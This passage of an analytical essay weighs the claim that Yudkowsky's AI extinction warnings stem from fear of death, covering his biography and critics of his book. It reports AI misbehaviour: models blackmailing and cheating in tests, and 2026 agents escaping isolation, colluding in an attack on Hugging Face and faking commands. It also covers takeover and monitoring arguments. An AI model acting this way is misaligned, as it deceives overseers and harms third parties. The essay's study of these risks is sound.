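Now suppose she reads Watkins and decides that Yudkowsky is so afraid of death that he would give the warning with probability 0.6 whether or not extinction is coming. She would hear it in 60 of the 100 worlds where extinction is coming and in 540 of the other 900. The warning is correct in 60 of those 600 worlds, which takes her back to the 10% she started with. If she thinks it equally likely that his warning is useful evidence or the product of this fear, she ends up at about 14%. Even a fairly strong suspicion, without proof, would therefore remove most of the weight she had given his warning.

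But it can't take her below 10%. That would require Yudkowsky to be more likely to warn people when there was no danger than when there was, and fear of death gives him no reason to do that. A reader who learns that a witness is useless should go back to whatever she thought before he spoke, because she hasn't learned that the danger is unreal.

She also keeps anything she has worked out for herself. Suppose she goes through the extinction argument step by step and thinks an argument this good would be three times as likely to exist if extinction were coming as if it weren't. This raises her probability of extinction from 10% to 25%, even if she gives Yudkowsky's word no weight. Other experts share his worry, and she would still have to decide how much weight to give their warnings.

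Yudkowsky told Horgan that "some people will be escapist regardless" of the facts about computers, so their escapism is weak evidence about those facts. By the same reasoning, if some people would expect a superintelligence whatever the facts were, their expectation is no evidence that one is coming.

### Whether fear of death explains everyone else too

Yudkowsky's defenders could answer Watkins in kind that fear of death might just as easily make people deny the danger. Nobody wants to believe that they and their children are about to die, and *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* says that "we have every incentive to disbelieve" the book's authors. Fear of death could also make people enthusiastic about AI, since the techno-utopian dream Thelot describes is one of escaping a body "bound-to-death".

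Rensin also explains visions of AI doom by the opposite motive, a wish for death. He describes three theories of suicide that Freud proposed between 1917 and 1923, in which people kill themselves because they turn their mixed feelings about others on themselves, long to return to the state before life, or want to punish themselves out of a guilty conscience. If both a fear of death and a wish for it can explain why people imagine AI killing everyone, it is hard to see what attitude to death would count against the explanation.

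Explanations based on money have the same problem. In The Batch's *The psychology of AI doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that some companies and researchers gain from making people afraid of AI. Ng has AI businesses, and could lose from regulation that this fear might bring. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

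This reply seriously weakens the biographical claim. Nearly everyone fears death to some degree, so if the fear can lead to warnings, denial or enthusiasm, it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky in particular came to give warnings. It also doesn't explain why he changed his mind, since on Watkins's account he hated death just as much before the change as after. MIRI's explanation, that he stopped expecting a smarter mind to share human values, is at least a reason other people can assess.

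The reply does less to restore Yudkowsky's credibility. If fear of death decides what everybody thinks about AI, a reader shouldn't take anyone's word for it, including his. And even if fear could have influenced both sides, it may not have, so a critic with good evidence that it influenced Yudkowsky could still use it. Fear might also push people harder toward one view than toward the others, which only evidence about how frightened people respond to AI could settle.

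Alexander deals with alleged motives in a better way, by looking for people who hold the belief without the motive. To answer the charge that AI companies invented the danger to help their businesses, he shows that academics with no company ties are also worried. He also found that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Amodei worked in the technology industry. The same check doesn't quite work for fear of death, because there is no group of people who have never had it. But some people fear death much more than others, and if Watkins's explanation applied generally, those people should be more worried about AI.

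### Readers who have to rely on trust

Piper's rule works well for Piper, who has argued with Yudkowsky about this for years, but less well for readers who have to take somebody's word for it. An early commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* wrote that he couldn't say how chemists know the structure of benzene, but believed them because he knew roughly how science works. Readers can't rely on AI researchers in the same way, because the researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would be deadly.

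Such readers can reasonably ask what Yudkowsky is like, but it matters what they look for. A participant in *Do we underuse the genetic heuristic*, a LessWrong discussion from 2014, distinguished between asking how reliable a person is and inferring from what he says that an irrational mechanism is at work in him. Watkins makes that kind of inference. Reliability is usually easier to check, because it depends on what the person has got right and wrong.

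The computer scientist Scott Aaronson read a draft of the book and recommended it on his blog in 2025. A reader commented that he was inclined to be sceptical because Yudkowsky had once put the chance that Covid came from a laboratory at about 80%. Aaronson agreed that this was too high, but replied that Yudkowsky had been prescient about AI, the subject he cared about most, and compared dwelling on the errors to nitpicking what Churchill got wrong about German rearmament. In 2008 Aaronson had considered the warnings "comically premature". He now thinks governments should be more cautious, though he is still much less confident of doom than the authors are.

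Yudkowsky expected AI to become very powerful when most computer scientists weren't thinking about it, and he expected some of the bad behaviour that has appeared since, such as systems that lie to reach a goal. But he was wrong about nanotechnology. His record gives readers reason to listen when he says that AI will go on improving, but less reason to take his word that everyone will die, because that prediction goes well beyond anything he has been right about.

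In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) describes abusive experiments and an interest in race science in the rationalist community, and argues that this history matters now that the community's former members want the public to trust them about AI. If they ask people to take their word, they can't object that only the argument matters, because it is fair to ask how good their judgement has been and whether they notice their mistakes.

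A motive can also affect an argument in a way that a careful reader would miss. Another commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* imagined a drug company whose scientists set out to prove that a new pill doesn't cause a particular side effect. They do the work honestly and they are right, but they put so much effort into that one question that nobody looks for other side effects, and the pill has one. A man who dreaded death might similarly spend twenty years honestly answering objections to the extinction claim without looking very hard for reasons to think we would survive. A reader who checked every step he wrote down wouldn't find the reasons he had missed.

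This gives readers a good reason to consult people who don't share Yudkowsky's fears, or who at least want him to be wrong. Piper wished she could call the book's unstated premises "fatally flawed" and tell her readers not to worry. She couldn't, but she noticed that the book had barely argued for them.

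## Whether his writings on death support the reading

The eulogy that Watkins quotes is one of many things Yudkowsky has written about death. He was writing about it years before his brother died. Most of the texts are dated, so a reader can check whether they came before or after his changes of mind about AI.

Much of the evidence for those changes comes from a series of posts he published in September and October 2008. They are frank, but he wrote them about six years after the main events and four years after his brother died. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he admits that he can't stand reading his old work and isn't sure what order things happened in, "let alone what year". Surviving messages from the time are better evidence.

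| Date | On death | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | | Wants superintelligence as fast as possible |
| 1997–98 | Notices that nanotechnology could end humanity | Wants AI sooner, so that it arrives first |
| 2000 | Mourns the transhumanist Sasha Chislenko | Co-founds an institute to build superintelligence, then has a first small doubt |
| 2001 | Writes that 150,000 people die every day | Publishes a long study of how to make an AI benevolent |
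| 2002–03 | | Decides that his early design would have killed everyone |
| 2004 | Writes the eulogy for his brother Yehuda | Still hopes to build a friendly AI |
| 2008 | Writes about God, annihilation and cryonics | Warns about AI in print, with some hope left |
| 2010–15 | Writes the Harry Potter novel | Works on alignment |
| 2022 | Announces "death with dignity" | Expects humanity to fail |

### In a hurry

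Yudkowsky (1996) wrote *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* at seventeen to tell an online mailing list about two essays he had just finished. One was about how little we could understand minds cleverer than ours, and offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The other was about making people more intelligent. He didn't mention death in describing either essay.

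His own later account of what drove him at that age isn't mainly about death either. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he recalls being troubled by how unfairly intelligence is distributed and wanting everyone to have more of it. (The "death spiral" is his term for an enthusiasm that feeds on itself, not a reference to dying.) He puts death first only when describing his later views, writing that when he considers people's bad luck, "I think first of death and old age". Later versions of the 1996 essay do complain about how many people die each day, so death was among his concerns well before 2004. But by this account it became the foremost one after he had chosen his life's work, which weakens the case that he took up AI to fight death.

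By 1997 he had an argument for building superintelligence that he thought nobody could escape. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth the same, so nothing is lost by building the machine. If p is the chance that life has a meaning, then:

advantage of building = p × (advantage if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs, with some pain, an argument he made when he was younger. He had reasoned that we should act as if life has a meaning, because our choices matter only if it does. Humans had failed to find that meaning, but a superintelligence could find it for us. He answered the objection that such a machine might wipe out humanity by saying that anyone who raised it was claiming either that wiping us out would be right, in which case the machine should do it, or that nothing is right, in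 which case there was no ground for complaint.

A young man with an overwhelming fear of ceasing to exist would hardly have been content with that answer, which allows the machine to kill him if it has good reasons. Yudkowsky may never have pictured this happening, and he later said the possibility of failure hadn't been real to him. Still, in an argument he was proud of, he put his allegiance to the Singularity ahead of his own survival.

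*Raised in Technophilia* (2008) describes a dispute about nanotechnology that Yudkowsky had around 1997 or 1998 with people who thought defending against it would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. While winning the argument, he noticed for the first time that humanity itself might not survive. Until then he had thought only individual lives were at risk. He concluded that he had missed this because he must have "flinched away from the thought of human extinction". He still wanted superintelligence quickly, but now his reason was that it had to arrive before nanoweapons did.

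In May 2000 members of the mailing list learned that Sasha Chislenko, another transhumanist, had died. Yudkowsky, who had never met him in person, posted a dozen-line farewell, *Re: Our friend Sasha Chislenko is dead* (2000). "His death was not necessary," he wrote. He believed Chislenko would otherwise have lived to see the Singularity, and he hoped this death would remind the others what they were fighting for and would be "among the last".

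This message fits Watkins's account of the early years very well. In it, death is the enemy and superintelligence will defeat it, perhaps within a few years, so in 2000 Yudkowsky's hatred of death was a reason to hurry. He wrote the message four and a half years before Yehuda died, so that hatred can't have begun with the bereavement.

### How the doubts began

Yudkowsky's first doubt about AI came the same year. He still thought a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. Then, as he tells it in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), it occurred to him that even if nothing was right or wrong, some people might still want the machine to do particular things, "such as not kill them".

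He was thinking of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Atkins would presumably prefer to stay alive whether or not life had a meaning, and Yudkowsky didn't want to take his money for something Atkins would regret. Yudkowsky saw this as a small flaw in an otherwise perfect theory. To fix it, he began to ask how anyone would write a fallback morality into a computer program. As he worked out the answer in detail, he gradually lost his belief that a clever machine would be good by itself.

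A thought about being killed does come in at the start, and a critic could add that Chislenko had died that same year. But the life in question was Atkins's, and Yudkowsky was bothered by a conflict of interest and by honesty between colleagues. When he wrote about Chislenko's death, he drew the opposite lesson.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had expanded the patch into a long technical document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which asked whether a machine mind would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile" and tried to design a benevolent one. In December of that year, two members of a mailing list were grieving for parents. Yudkowsky wrote that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he fully intended to keep it that way. When someone asked whether this applied only to his family, Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Re: Thoughts on death* that of course it did not. Every day 150,000 people die, he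 wrote, each as real as the parents the two had lost. He said he had mentioned his grandparents because a statistic is no use to someone in mourning, and that other people's attachments have "no more and no less value than my own".

At twenty-two, then, he had all four grandparents, a strong objection to death, and a worked-out worry that AI might turn out hostile.

The break with his old views came a little later. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) puts it in late 2002, while the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* says 2003. By his account, it came from a science fiction story he never finished. In the plot, a mindless physical effect forced a certain event to happen, and so also forced the chain of events leading up to it. He already knew that human thought and natural selection could produce intricate results, but he had been treating them as opposites. This third example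 made him see that all three push the future into a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

Once Yudkowsky thought of intelligence that way, he saw that a machine might steer towards anything, depending on what its makers had put into it. He re-examined the design he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, as far as it was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run", and wiped out humanity along the way for no purpose.

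This episode is a difficulty for a critic who believes that science fiction is never about predicting the future, because playing with a plot led Yudkowsky to a claim about how real machines would behave. A reader can follow his reasoning without knowing how he felt about dying. His account, in which a clear insight changed his mind, is also exactly the story he would like to be true, and he told it years later to readers he was training to change their minds. The document from 2001 shows, without relying on his memory, that he was already taking the problem seriously.

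### The eulogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died in 2004, aged nineteen. In the passages Watkins quotes, Eliezer says goodbye to him, then adds that there isn't much point, "since there's no one to hear". He refuses any comfort on Yehuda's behalf and writes that the true eulogy should be that no sentient being deserves death.

A longer extract appears in *Not Very Anti-Death* (2012), a blog post whose writer disagrees with him. In it, Yudkowsky turns from his brother's death to everyone else's and converts deaths into time. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 6,250 people die every hour. The attack on the World Trade Center therefore "killed half an hour". All the people cryonics organisations had ever frozen equalled one minute of deaths. Twenty thousand people died while he wrote the essay, which implies that he spent a little over three hours on it. He wonders at atheists who can look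 at all this without hoping to change it.

Nearly all of these ideas, including the figure of 150,000, were already in the messages of 2000 and 2001. The anger at people who make excuses for death is new. He plainly grieves for Yehuda, and then for strangers. He does not dwell on the prospect of his own death anywhere in these extracts.

Watkins also mentions that Yudkowsky gave $1,800 to his own institute in his brother's memory, following the Jewish custom of giving to charity after a death. The sum is a multiple of eighteen, which stands for life in Jewish tradition. The donation is good evidence for the mild interpretation, because it shows that he saw the work on AI as an answer to death while he was grieving. But it doesn't help the biographical claim much. By 2004 he already believed that a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone, and he went on hoping to build a good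 one. As far as the record shows, his brother's death changed neither the belief nor the hope. It may have made him more determined or kept him working on the problem longer than he otherwise would have, and nobody can rule that out from published texts.

### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is the best single text for defending Watkins's reading, better than the eulogy. In it, Yudkowsky writes that he failed to stop and rethink in 2001 because he hadn't understood in his gut that "Nature was allowed to kill me", a phrase he uses repeatedly. He compares his plan for superintelligence to building a gun, loading it and holding it to his own head. Read alone, these lines suggest that he discovered the danger of AI by realizing that he was mortal.

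In between, though, he says that the proverb that teenagers think they are immortal never applied to him. He always wore his seat belt, and *Raised in Technophilia* adds that he was reluctant to learn to drive because cars looked so dangerous. He had instead thought the Future was indestructible. He wrote of his younger self's attitude, "Lives could be lost, but not the Future," and he valued the Future as "far more important than my own life".

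If we take him at his word, "me" is shorthand for himself and everyone else. A psychologically minded reader might go further. Most young people feel invulnerable and learn slowly that they aren't. Yudkowsky knew early that he could die, and he seems to have transferred the feeling of invulnerability to the future of the species. When he lost it, he described the loss in the words other people use about their own mortality. This account of the essay is plausible and rather moving, but it reverses the bold interpretation. Watkins thinks AI stands in for death in Yudkowsky's work, whereas in this account the language of one man's death stands in for extinction.

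*Beyond the Reach of God*, written four days later, explains where he thinks the feeling of safety came from. As a small child in an Orthodox family, he believed that God might not fetch you a lemonade but would step in if things got bad enough, and would certainly never let a mind be annihilated. The expectation of safety outlasted this belief, which he had lost long before. By one account he was "nearly a full-blown atheist" at eleven, and Yudkowsky (2000), in *RELI: My secret is out*, dated his first disagreements to age five, though he hid them from his family until July 2000.

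He devised a thought experiment to get rid of it. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on or off by a fixed rule, according to how many of their neighbours are on. Mathematicians have shown that such a grid can carry out any computation, so in principle it could contain thinking creatures. God could interfere with a computer running the grid, but he could not change what the rule would produce from a given start, any more than he could change the answer to a sum. In that world a Genghis Khan can torture people, die happy and never be punished, because nothing in the rule prevents it. Yudkowsky then asks whether our own world is like this.

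Yudkowsky says he used to believe that "the extinction of humanity was not allowed". He writes that peasants in the twelfth century could do nothing to save themselves from annihilation, and adds, "That's how it is for people, and it isn't any different for planets."

This text joins the two subjects more closely than any other, and it shows that Yudkowsky's thinking about extinction is related to his thinking about death. But it connects them through an argument that because no guardian prevents the death of one person, we shouldn't count on one to prevent the death of everyone. This removes a reason for feeling safe, and it applies equally to asteroids and plagues. It doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence would kill us, which depends on how people build machines.

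The same essay, from October 2008, also presents superintelligence as a possible saviour. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence might one day make the universe fairer, so that children could burn a finger but would never get run over by a car. In Watkins's three stages, Yudkowsky's hope gives way to fear, but this essay contains both.

### Cryonics and the Dementors

Yudkowsky has argued for many years for cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures as soon as they die, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he raises the possibility that a computer programmer who buys a life-insurance policy and signs a few papers might survive into the far future "while Einstein rots in a grave". He thinks people dismiss the idea in ten seconds because a just God would never allow anything so ridiculous. He advises readers who would rather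 not brood on any of this to sign themselves and their families up for cryonics, perhaps send a cheque to a group working on extinction risks, and wear a seat belt.

If anything Yudkowsky promotes is self-regarding, it is cryonics. Someone terrified of dying would surely find it attractive, but so would someone who thought every death was a waste, and he also recommends it for other people's families. Cryonics also gave him an unusual reason to worry about extinction, because frozen people would need a surviving civilisation to revive them.

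His main essay on death, "You Only Live Twice", is a postscript to the book of his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about whether AI would improve itself explosively. It comes straight after Hanson's essay "We Agree: Get Froze". The two men agreed about death, though they had not come to agree about AI.

The Harry Potter novel takes the subject further than anything else he has published. In J. K. Rowling's books, Dementors are hooded creatures that feed on happiness, and wizards drive them off with a Patronus, a shining animal that they summon with a happy memory. Yudkowsky's Harry can't summon one until chapter 45, when he realises that Dementors are death and that the usual charm works only by keeping the wizard's mind off death. He thinks instead of a time when humanity will have ended death. His Patronus takes a human form and destroys the Dementor, which wizards had believed impossible.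 *Not Very Anti-Death* singles out this chapter as showing the same attitude as the eulogy.

In an earlier chapter Harry tells Dumbledore that he wants to live one more day, that he will want the same tomorrow, and that by induction he wants to live for ever. Yudkowsky gave Horgan the same reasoning about himself, so there is some reason to read Harry as speaking for him. But Yudkowsky evidently knew the difference between fearing one's own death and caring about everyone's. The character governed by fear of his own death is the villain, Voldemort, who murders people so that he can't die, whereas Harry's happy thought is about everyone.

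### Expecting to lose

For a long time, Yudkowsky kept his worry about superintelligence separate from any prediction of when it would come. In *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), he wrote that being concerned about it didn't mean expecting it soon. By November 2021 he was calling the situation "incredibly grim", and in April 2022 he wrote of "death with dignity".

Yudkowsky used "death with dignity", a phrase usually heard in hospitals and in arguments about assisted dying, to propose something close to the opposite of accepting the end gracefully. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, sums up his post as saying that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise the logarithm of its odds of survival. On that scale, doubling the odds is worth the same wherever you start. Raising our chances from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising them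 from 10% to 18%, so work that will almost certainly fail can still be worth doing well. The reply accepts the arithmetic for the sake of argument but calls the slogan demotivating. It prefers "play to your outs", a card player's expression for playing as though the cards you need are still to come.

Here he describes the fate of the species in language normally used for one person's deathbed, which again supports the mild interpretation. He also wrote this about twenty years after he decided that superintelligence could kill everyone. His despair was about whether researchers would solve alignment in time.

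Yudkowsky expects AI to kill him too, and the book's website has a page, *What does it do to your daily life*, on how he and Soares live with that expectation. They write that they don't pay into pensions, but that this means little because they could afford to retire tomorrow. When people ask why they don't take out thirty-year loans that they expect never to have to repay, they answer that they would have to lie to the bank. They say that believing the end is near "doesn't have to make you stupid" and needn't stop anyone from living fully in whatever time is left.

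The page is composed and slightly irritable, with no sign of terror. But writers who want the public to trust them have good reason to sound composed, so the page is better evidence of how they want to be seen than of how afraid either of them is.

### Whether the order fits

Yudkowsky had published on the danger of AI three years before his brother Yehuda died, and had abandoned his old design at least a year before the death. The simplest form of the biographical claim, that losing his brother turned him against AI, is therefore false.

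Watkins doesn't say that, and his defenders have a better version. A man who can't accept death might first imagine a power that will abolish it and then, when that hope fails, imagine the same power killing everyone. This would fit the order of events, in which the preoccupation with death came before both the machine that abolishes it and the machine that kills everyone. The essay of October 2008, in which both machines appear, even looks as if he wrote it during the change.

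His early predictions lend some support to this version, since a man who needed rescuing from death would need the rescue to come within his lifetime. Torres, in Truthdig, recalls that in 1996 Yudkowsky expected the Singularity in 2021 and soon changed this to 2025. The Singularity and the nanotechnology disaster he expected by 2010 were both due before he turned fifty.

This version is hard to refute, because if Yudkowsky had stayed hopeful, a critic could equally have called his hope a flight from death. But some evidence could count against it.

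If feelings about death were shaping Yudkowsky's view of AI, the view should have changed when people near him died. Chislenko's death made him want to go faster, but Yehuda's death, the worst blow he has written about, did not change his view. The big change came in 2002 or 2003, when nothing in his published recollections suggests that anyone near him had died. The biographical claim would be much stronger if private letters from those years showed him brooding on his own mortality in the weeks when he turned against his old design.

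People who share only one of Yudkowsky's attitudes provide another check, and *Not Very Anti-Death* describes two. Aubrey de Grey, who has devoted his career to ending ageing, said that he had never been convinced that losing all of humanity at once was much worse than losing 150,000 people a day. He hates death but isn't especially troubled by extinction. The post's writer finds that he is "not all that anti-death", and would have doubts about a world without death because it would have so few children. Yet he thinks extinction would be incredibly bad, since it would cut off all the happiness of future people. Hanson is a third person who has one attitude without the other. These cases prove nothing about Yudkowsky, but they do show that neither hatred of death nor dread of extinction requires the other.

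A third test would come if researchers solved alignment and other experts agreed that they had. Yudkowsky should then want somebody to build the machine if he means what he writes, but if it stands for death, he should keep dreading it and find new reasons to. He has already told Vox that he would want it built, which at least commits him in advance.

Even so, hatred of death was one of the reasons Yudkowsky kept working on superintelligence in his early twenties, and if he hadn't been working on it, he might never have noticed the danger.

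### Fear of dying and objection to death

The "overwhelming fear" that Watkins attributes to Yudkowsky is a fear for himself, which is different from a hatred of death. A cure that worked for only one person would satisfy that person if they feared only their own death, but if they objected to death morally, they would take it and still be angry. Many people feel both, but the two can lead to different behaviour, and a text can show one without the other.

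Yudkowsky has repeatedly objected to death on moral grounds in his published writing for a quarter of a century. He mourned a man he had never met, told the bereaved that their parents mattered as much as his own family, and in a eulogy turned from his brother's death to the fifty-five million strangers who die each year. He has also described something he valued above his own life, and when he imagined sacrificing humanity for better successors, the sacrifice would have included him.

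The evidence for personal fear is weaker. It includes his reluctance to drive, his interest in cryonics and his wish to live one more day, repeated indefinitely. These could reflect terror, or ordinary prudence in someone who enjoys being alive. He explains that he had always known he could die, which makes his line about Nature being allowed to kill him sound less like fear than it does out of context.

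Published writing is a poor place to look for a private fear of death, because people tend to keep such fears to themselves. Objecting on principle to everyone's death would also be a respectable way to hide a fear of one's own. Watkins may be right that Yudkowsky has this fear, but he presents it as something one can read in the work, and most of the work doesn't show it.

Fear of his own death and moral objection to death would probably bias Yudkowsky in opposite directions. If AI is about to kill him, fear for his own life is an obvious reason to want it stopped. Moral objection to death makes the ban he asks for much harder to accept. By the eulogy's figures, fifty-five million people die each year, so if a friendly superintelligence could have ended death, a twenty-year ban would allow more than a billion preventable deaths. At twenty he used similar reasoning to argue for building superintelligence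 quickly. To reach his present view, he had to become convinced that it would kill everyone, even though his hatred of death gave him a strong reason to want it soon.

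## Whether the extinction claim can be tested on its own terms

Several critics have attacked Yudkowsky's argument at length without relying on any theory about his feelings toward death. Most wrote in the months after the book appeared, when there was little evidence from real systems. In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to access, which gave both sides evidence to examine.

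### Kraus's three questions

Kraus, who reviewed the book for the national-security site Lawfare, thinks even a small chance of extinction is too high. But he doesn't find the book's argument conclusive, because it depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

One issue is how hard alignment is. Besides the space probe, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a nuclear reactor, where a reaction can run away faster than the operators can respond, and to computer security, which has to hold against a clever attacker that could here be the AI itself. Kraus replies that other comparisons suggest alignment is easier. Nuclear weapons descend from explosives that were already lethal, while superintelligence would descend from chat assistants that are mostly harmless.

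Kraus puts most of his hope in using AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus can still imagine a system that has useful ideas and is aligned enough to "consistently avoid murdering people". The second objection is more serious because it would apply to help from any source. Researchers could also test it by planting known flaws in alignment proposals and seeing whether experts find them.

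Kraus also asks whether a misaligned AI would win. In the book's story, Sable gets past one obstacle after another, and Kraus treats these obstacles as defenses to strengthen. Researchers could refuse to run a model that thinks in a language they can't read. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could guard their pathogens, and cheap language models could read everything a stronger one writes. Billions of other AI agents might also oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side, so they might cooperate with each other and leave us out.

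Kraus also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. He expects job losses, scams and accidents to alarm the public, and each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people respond well to shocks. They add that methods developed on an AI too weak to kill everyone will face new conditions once the AI is strong enough to do so, like a spacecraft tested only on Earth. Kraus asks why the change should be so abrupt. If abilities grow smoothly, the last safe system will be only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one.

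That is a good objection to the idea of a sudden leap in ability, but behaviour could still change suddenly. A dishonest bank clerk may behave perfectly for years and steal on the first night he can get away with it, even if he is no cleverer than he was the day before.

Kraus thought it implausible that a company would hardly test an AI as advanced as Sable. Anthropic regularly runs hacking tests on its models before releasing them, and much of the trouble in 2026 happened during such tests.

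### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more hostile case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated work for training AI agents and aims to automate the whole economy, so the treaty Yudkowsky wants would be very bad for their business. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but the argument holds up fairly well.

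A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could show it is wrong. Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence, so they ask what the theory predicts about the systems we have. Millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies trained the models repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that anybody's good behaviour could be dismissed that way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but it is reasonable to eat the cookies unless there is specific evidence of such a plan.

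However, we know much more about why coworkers bake than about what months of training do to a model. The comparison is a stronger objection to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour by models. Their online supplement lists cases in which models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks, and flattered users or led them into delusions. It also includes Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this is exactly what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues point out that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person. They think a theory of "human drives" fits the list better.

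A commenter who annotated the essay on LessWrong replied that hardly any human would start calling himself Hitler because his employer had told him not to avoid politically incorrect claims, which is roughly what happened to Grok. The commenter also mentioned some models' fixation on spirals, which has no obvious human equivalent. No current model could survive without people, so even one that wanted to take over would have no reason to try yet, which would explain the missing plots. That is a sensible point, but it is also what Barnett and colleagues complain about, because it means the theory need not predict anything until it is too late.

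Their best technical argument is against the comparison with natural selection. Selection can change a brain only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing the animal has learned. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think it is more like learning within one lifetime, where results are easier to predict. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

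This weakens the story about sugar and sucralose. But the LessWrong commenter observed that people who grow up in cultures that condemn extramarital sex still have it. Upbringing predicts what people will say is wrong better than it predicts what they will do when tempted, and the dispute about AI is over what it will do.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that humanity gets only one try. They expect AIs to spend a long time in the position Microsoft is in now, too strong for anyone to simply switch off but too weak to conquer the world, while engineers find and fix faults. OpenAI made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 this way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising unfriendly dragons, which will kill you once they grow up, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly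 would help.

The extinction claim would be refuted if somebody built a superintelligence by current methods and anyone survived, but nobody would be left to observe that it was true. A fairer criticism than calling the claim untestable is that Yudkowsky and Soares rarely say in advance how weaker systems should behave if the argument is right, even though most of its premises have consequences for those systems.

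### A rebuttal with numbers

Another critic, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, names five points at which the disaster might not happen and puts a probability on each. There is a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents. There is a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and then a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods fail too. Humanity has a 40% chance of failing to shut the technology down after a near miss, and the AI has an 80% chance of being able to kill or disempower everyone. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have gone badly:

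0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The result is 2.6%, or about 2.9% assuming, as the extinction claim does, that somebody builds the machine. The critic is a self-described optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but still finds a one-in-forty chance appalling.

Nearly all the disagreement with Yudkowsky comes from the two figures for alignment. If both chances of failure were 90% instead of 30%, the total would rise to 23%. The critic is hopeful about ordinary training because developers deliberately reward good behaviour in many different situations, whereas natural selection involved no deliberate effort to prevent contraception. The 70% chance that better methods would succeed is harder to justify, because it applies only after ordinary training has failed and alignment has turned out to be difficult.

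The critic also expects an accident larger than Chernobyl before any AI could take over the world, and thinks people would probably react by shutting down the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clumsy enough to cause such an accident would be much weaker than a superintelligence, so people might respond to the wrong danger. They point out that Covid didn't lead to stricter rules for laboratories. The critic thinks tightening the rules on an old technology is very different from banning a new one that has just killed millions.

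### What the premises predict about weaker systems

The argument's six premises can be sorted by what they imply about AI that is too weak to kill everyone.

| Premise | What to expect from weaker systems | Can anyone test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can far surpass people at predicting and steering | AI overtakes experts in one field after another | Yes, one field at a time |
| Nobody chooses the goals of a system that engineers grow | Developers fail to foresee or fully explain what their models do | Yes |
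| Training produces wants that only loosely match its target | Models do things nobody wanted, especially in unfamiliar situations | Yes for actions, only indirectly for wants |
| Almost any goal favours gaining resources and removing obstacles | Agents with ordinary tasks seek money, access or allies and work around restrictions | Yes for these actions, no for killing |
| Humans would lose a conflict | Nothing, since weaker systems should lose | No |
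| Humanity gets one chance | Very little, beyond a warning that fixes may stop working | No |

Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go as evidence for the premise about AI surpassing people. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. They would be "moderately surprised" if, as of 2025, AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. People can eventually check this forecast, but it covers only when such AI will arrive, not what it will do to us.

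### The agents of 2026

In their review of the book's first year, Yudkowsky and colleagues emphasise the agents that began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were attacking other companies by July. Ajeya Cotra investigated the attack on Hugging Face for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) describes what surprised her.

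OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they worked on a benchmark of hacking problems, but 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and 700 took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They had worked out a way to cheat on any problem in the benchmark, though Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts she studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

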